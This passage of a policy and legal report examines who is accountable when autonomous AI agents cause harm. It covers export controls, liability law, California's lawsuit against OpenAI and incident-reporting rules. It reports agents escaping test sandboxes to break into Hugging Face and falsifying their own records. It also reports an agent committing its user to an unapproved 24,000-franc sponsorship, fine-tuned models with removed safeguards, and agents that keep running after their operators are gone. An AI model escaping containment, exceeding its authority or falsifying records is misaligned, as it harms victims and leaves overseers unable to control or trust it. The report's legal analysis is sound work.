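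The Shanghai company has duties under European law and tested its original model, but nobody has to test the start-up's derivative as a model, because the start-up's changes are too small to make it a provider. If fine-tuning has weakened the refusals, the private person receives a model whose safeguards no law required anyone to check. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the start-up would have further duties if it sold a tool for screening job applicants, but those duties would cover the tool and not the published weights.

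A one-sentence change to the Shanghai company's licence could reverse the start-up's position. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where people may use its model, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the model's provider. The Shanghai company could therefore avoid its European duties, and the much smaller start-up would have to take them on or choose another model. Taking them on would mean documenting training it did not carry out and summarising training material it has never seen.

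California's law would cover the Shanghai company if it had used ten times as much computing power, though the heavier duties would apply only if its revenue also exceeded $500 million. Even then, the federal government would have no general means of stopping Americans from downloading the model. In China, the company's duty to register ends in practice once it publishes the model, because the draft controls exclude technology that is already public. A foreigner who copies the weights from Hugging Face to another site is not exporting them from China.

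### When the copies are already abroad

Only the developer's own government is well placed to prevent a release. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by other means. Brussels and Washington can mostly just respond afterwards. The Commission could order the Shanghai company to withdraw its model, and Hugging Face might remove the files, but copies already downloaded, including the one in Lisbon, would remain. A fine is a threat to a company that sells API access to European customers, but a company that only publishes weights and has no assets in Europe could ignore it, as could an anonymous person who uploads derivatives.

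Rules on hosts and commercial users can still limit how widely a model spreads. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work after publication only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious chokepoint for a very large model such as Kimi K3, which most people can use only through a company that hosts it or rents them chips. A government could restore some of the oversight lost when a developer publishes the weights by requiring these companies to check their customers, log use and report abuse. The hosting order that the Trump administration considered would have been cruder, since it would have made American hosts liable for models because they were Chinese, regardless of how customers used them.

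Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that a rule that took effect on 16 November requires overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of chips reaching unauthorised users. It is meant to stop Chinese developers from training models on rented American chips, so it may slow future releases. It does not require data centres to find out which weights a customer is running, and it does not address models small enough to run on a home computer.

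Governments can also set conditions for selling a product. Just Security proposes requiring any capable model, open or closed and from any country, to pass tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies may offer it on the American market. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed that evaluators can examine a Chinese model without its developer's permission once the model is available. Such a rule would influence hospitals and banks, which would not want to buy a product that had failed. It would also avoid singling out models by nationality. Sharma, who also opposes doing so, favours inspecting open and closed models alike and limiting country-based lists to government purchases.

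Governments have sometimes influenced large users through pressure rather than law. In 2025, Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure, according to Sharma. The weights were still free to download in Malaysia, as elsewhere. The same pressure would not affect a criminal, who does not announce which model he is using and can rent chips from a host in a country without these rules.

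## Who is accountable for harm done by a system no developer controls?

A court cannot fine an AI system or send it to prison, so anyone harmed by one has to find a person or company to pursue. A victim who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against harm it could have foreseen. Under product liability, the victim must show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. In a criminal case, prosecutors usually have to prove intent. When a company's own agent escapes, the victim can normally identify the company, and it can probably pay, but a victim cannot sue an operator who can't be found.

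### Six possible defendants

Suppose an agent breaks into a bookshop's website and deletes customers' orders. The agent runs on a rented server, using a modified open-weight model in a free harness, and it reaches the site through a stranger's hijacked router.

The developer of the original model probably has the most money. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that American product liability generally excludes misuse and later modification that the maker could not reasonably foresee. This defence is weak for the developer of an open-weight model, because thousands of published derivatives show that people remove safeguards. The developer has a better argument about causation, since one person removed the safeguards and another sent the agent to the shop. American courts also often refuse damages for purely financial loss in negligence cases.

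Whoever published the modified model took a more specific risk, especially if they advertised that it refuses nothing. The bookshop would still have to prove that the modification mattered. Tests could help, such as those showing that the derivative on Prime Intellect's servers refused far fewer harmful requests than the original. But the maker of a derivative may be an anonymous user with no money.

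Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, passed as AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability.

The responsibility of the harness's author is harder to determine. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao compares him to a client who hires an independent contractor. Such a client chooses the result but not the method, and is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. Responsibility would then fall on whoever built or deployed the agent without a spending limit or a requirement to ask for confirmation.

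This is easier to apply to a commercial assistant than to the bookshop's attacker. Volunteers may have written the harness, while the operator set its permissions and another company trained the model. In the United States, strict product liability applies to those in the business of supplying products, which may exclude someone who gives code away. Operators could also benefit from supervising less under the contractor comparison. Yao partly addresses this problem by assigning more fault to users who knowingly grant an agent broad autonomy.

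A host usually becomes responsible only after somebody tells it about a problem. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company is not liable for illegal material it stores for a customer unless it learns of the material and fails to act promptly. The Act also rules out any general duty to monitor customers. A host that ignored the bookshop's complaint would be in a much weaker position than one that never received it. It is less clear how a rule about stored material applies to an attack launched from a rented machine.

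The operator has the closest connection to the harm. If they ordered the break-in, they intended it. If they gave the agent a lawful task, the bookshop would have to show that the operator supervised it carelessly. In the case of the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, Yao would ask how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. The evidence would include prompts, configuration files and publication times, and an operator can delete much of it. Yao suggests that courts could treat missing records as evidence against whoever controlled the logging.

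The owner of a hijacked router is usually another victim. To hold a householder liable, a court would have to find that people owe strangers a duty to secure their routers. A business that ignored a published warning about a flaw in its server would have a weaker defence.

Several defendants can share liability and sue one another, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Meta, for example, blamed its testing partner Irregular for giving its model internet access. A victim could sue Meta, which could then sue Irregular.

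### Computer-crime law when nobody chose the target

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. For the Supreme Court, the limits of authorisation depend on which parts of a system a person was entitled to access, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. OpenAI's agents plainly entered parts of Hugging Face's systems that were closed to them, but it is difficult to find a person who intended them to do so.

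The statute fits the attacker who used Cairn against online shops. His agents chose how to get in, but he wanted them to succeed. A 1991 appeals court ruling supports treating that intent as enough. Robert Morris had released a self-replicating program that spread through university, government and military computers without further direction. The court upheld his conviction because he had intended the access, though not the damage.

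The CFAA is much harder to apply when a person wanted something lawful. The Australian man who asked his AI assistant to get him a place in a fitness class did not ask it to hack anyone. At OpenAI, staff told agents to attack test targets, but put the agents in sandboxes to keep them away from real targets.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that prosecutors could rely on recklessness instead. The CFAA covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. The paper argues that disabling a capable model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to outside networks could be reckless. But recklessness in this provision applies only to the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove intentional access. The paper relies on Morris's case and one in which a Porsche company's remote software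 update damaged a car. In both, the defendant had deliberately sent software to somebody else's machine, whereas OpenAI had not deliberately sent its agents to Hugging Face.

Companies can commit crimes through their employees, but Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* points out that a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Evidence that employees overlooked alerts would show that they were careless, but not that they intended a break-in.

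Victims can also bring civil claims under the CFAA, for instance if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. They must still show that somebody violated the statute, which excludes claims for negligent software design. The bookshop therefore could not avoid having to prove intent by arguing only that the model or harness was badly designed.

Amazon sued Perplexity, whose agent could act for customers on Amazon's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that in August a federal appeals court considered the user, not Perplexity, to have accessed Amazon's computers, and held that Amazon was unlikely to win. If other courts agree, victims of an agent acting for a user would have a weaker claim against its supplier and would have to pursue the user. The ruling does not resolve the cases of escaped agents, because OpenAI had started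 those agents itself and they had no outside user.

President Trump's June order does not resolve the problem of intent either, because the prosecutions it prioritises still depend on existing criminal statutes. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, identifies a possible gap in British law too, and raises the question of when it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. Legislators would have to define "release" carefully, because a broad definition could cover both a developer that publishes weights and one that tests agents in a badly sealed sandbox.

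### California's suit against OpenAI

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so he does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in.

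The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, but removed their safeguards and tested them in an environment they could exploit. In the weeks before the attack, the state says, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The complaint also covers later discoveries, including an intrusion into foreign government databases containing health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

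Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that the company answered subpoenas with a little public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is true, the state does not yet know how serious most of the 80 incidents were.

California argues that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading customers and the public with promises of secure test environments and constant oversight. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also argues OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance because it could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something a whole community is entitled to,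 such as clean water.

The claim that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack has strong support, because the company's own technical report describes warning signs from May onwards. The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. OpenAI could also argue that there is no continuing nuisance for a court to end, because it has corrected the failures in its tests.

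The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from practices the state considers risky. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The maximum would be far higher if the court counted every customer who received a misleading promise. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could affect the company more, but the judge would have to decide what adequate containment and monitoring involve.

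OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying misaligned activity. Similar incidents elsewhere could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but they do not show that it took reasonable care.

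Four advocacy groups have brought a wider case under the same law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. Other states have been more cautious about the Hugging Face attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a coalition of 15 states that want information from OpenAI.

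California's case is at an early stage. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on 23 November that Bonta had explained the case in his newsletter, accusing OpenAI of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. No ruling had been reported by early December, so the state's claims remain allegations.

### Defective software under the new European rules

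The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026, and each member state must write it into national law. A claimant must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

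The directive counts software as a product. Its preamble, reproduced by Lexaris, covers software on a device, in the cloud or supplied as a service, and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. But it excludes information and "the mere source code of software", so a court might have to decide whether a file of weights is software or only information, whereas a finished chatbot would much more clearly be software.

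Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. The bookshop could not recover anything for its orders, and neither could Hugging Face for its break-in. A person whose family photographs an agent deleted might have a claim. Businesses have to rely on contracts and national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

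The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This is to avoid hampering research and innovation, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The exclusion would probably cover someone who publishes a derivative as a hobby. It is less certain to cover Moonshot, which publishes Kimi K3's weights but also sells access to the model, and whose licence sets conditions for large hosting businesses.

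A company that builds a commercial product on free software is liable for defects in that software. Suppose a firm sells a home assistant based on a hobbyist's modified version of an AI model, and a fault in the modified version makes the assistant delete a customer's photographs. The customer can claim from the firm but not from the hobbyist, who never placed a product on the market, and the model's original developer may owe the customer nothing either. The firm therefore has a reason to test the modified version. If a person downloads it and runs it at home, no one has sold them a product, so no seller has that reason to test it.

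### Who has to report an incident?

Victims and regulators can only pursue incidents that they know about. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers:

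- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

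The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did not cause damage on that scale. OpenAI might have had to report it as deception because some agents falsified parts of their own records, but the company could have disputed that the falsification materially increased a catastrophic risk. Google's argument that its Gemini intrusions were too harmless to disclose would probably have succeeded under SB 53. New York's RAISE Act will shorten the reporting period to 72 hours, but that does not help if an incident falls outside the definition.

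The EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches, even if they injure no one, and sets a five-day deadline for an initial report on them. But the Act largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far its duties extended to the unreleased model behind most of the agents at Hugging Face.

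Neither law would require the bookshop's attacker to report anything. SB 53's reporting duty applies to developers, and a developer that published its model's weights may never hear about the attack. The EU's AI Act places no reporting duty on people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Once its high-risk rules apply, a business that uses a self-hosted model for a regulated purpose, such as screening job applicants, will have to report serious incidents. Most self-hosted agents, including those that write code or answer email, are not used for these regulated purposes.

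The victim of an attack may have to report it even if the attacker does not. Under the EU's data protection law, a shop that loses customers' personal data must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach. The report would record a data breach but might not mention an AI agent, because the shop might not know that one was responsible. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents but does not require them to.

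Even voluntary reports from well-resourced organisations varied in the summer. The Institute for Security and Technology considered AISI's the most comprehensive and asked what a standard disclosure form should contain. For incidents involving self-hosted models, it would be useful if the form also covered the harness, the host and whether anyone else could run the same weights, though victims would often have to leave those fields blank.

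### Four proposals and three kinds of case

**Strict liability** means that a person or company must pay for harm it caused even if it was careful. It would help victims most when a company's own agent escapes, because they would not have to prove what the company should have foreseen. Yao would hold developers strictly liable under product law when an agent abandons its user's goal. This could discourage careless testing, but if the rule also covered strangers' copies of open-weight models, a developer would have to pay for harm from uses it could neither see nor stop. It might then stop publishing weights. A foreign developer with no assets in the country could ignore the judgment.

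Making the operator strictly liable would avoid that problem. *The Agent Economy* (2026) calls this sponsor liability and objects that operators would keep agents under tight control, which would limit what the agents could do. For someone whose website an agent has damaged, that tighter control is the main benefit. But a court can collect only what the operator has, which may be very little if the operator is a private person with a rented server.

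**Compulsory insurance** would provide compensation even when the operator has no money, as car insurance does. Insurers could also charge more for agents with broad permissions. But they would need enough claims to calculate prices, and would probably exclude deliberate crimes. According to the complaint by Platkin LLP, Anthropic warned investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, governments would have to cap liability or cover part of the loss themselves.

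*The Agent Economy* proposes moving gradually from sponsor liability towards insurance and collateral. An agent would set aside cryptocurrency as collateral to compensate anyone it harms, so a victim could receive payment without finding the operator. The deposit would have to be large. A deposit of $10,000, twice the estimated cost of running the models in the Cairn campaign, would have given each of 100 breached companies only $100. The attacker would also have had no reason to make the deposit.

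**Registration of operators** would let victims identify who ran the agent that harmed them. It would add little when OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents escape, since those companies can search their own records, although agent identifiers could reveal the source sooner. Criminals would not register, even if law-abiding operators did. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers an alternative that does not require advance registration. An investigator exposes the agent to distinctive content, known as a canary, which lets the model's vendor find the matching session and account in its logs. This works only for models that a vendor hosts.

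Legislators could require hosts, meaning cloud companies and sellers of inference, to verify customers, keep records and respond to complaints within a set time. Such records might have led to a suspect in the campaign that Gambit investigated. Legislators would have to decide how long hosts should keep the records and who may see them, because the logs would also contain innocent customers' private work. If they wanted hosts to look for misuse before receiving a complaint, they would also have to write an exception to any rule against general monitoring. These duties would not help against a model running on a private or hijacked computer.

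| Proposal | A company's own agent escapes | A known operator's agent does harm | Nobody can find the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The victim need not prove carelessness | The victim can recover what the operator can afford | There is no defendant, unless developers or hosts are liable too |
| Compulsory insurance | It covers ordinary losses, but perhaps not a catastrophe | It pays if the operator bought a policy | It pays only through a fund for uninsured losses |
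| Registration | It adds little | It confirms who is responsible | It helps only if the operator registered |
| Duties on hosts | They add little if the developer runs the agent itself | The host can stop the agent and preserve evidence | They may identify the operator if the machine was rented |

A fund like those used in motor insurance could compensate victims in the last column. In many countries, insurers pay into a fund for people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. Model providers and hosts could pay into a similar fund for damage by untraced agents. However, careful companies would then be paying for other people's crimes, and the fund would need some evidence that an agent had caused the loss, because an ordinary hacker can leave similar traces.

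An agent that pays its own bills could keep running after its operator lost interest or died. *Self-Sovereign Agent* considers giving such agents a limited legal identity, so that a court could fine them or require them to carry insurance. It warns that people could use this identity to avoid liability, so it would also hold liable anyone who enables or profits from the agent. It also suggests that courts should be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds. But it notes that whoever has the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money, and that the payment network's rules give nobody a way to disable the wallet. To collect a fine, a court would have to obtain the keys or intercept the money when the agent spent it at a company that obeys court orders.
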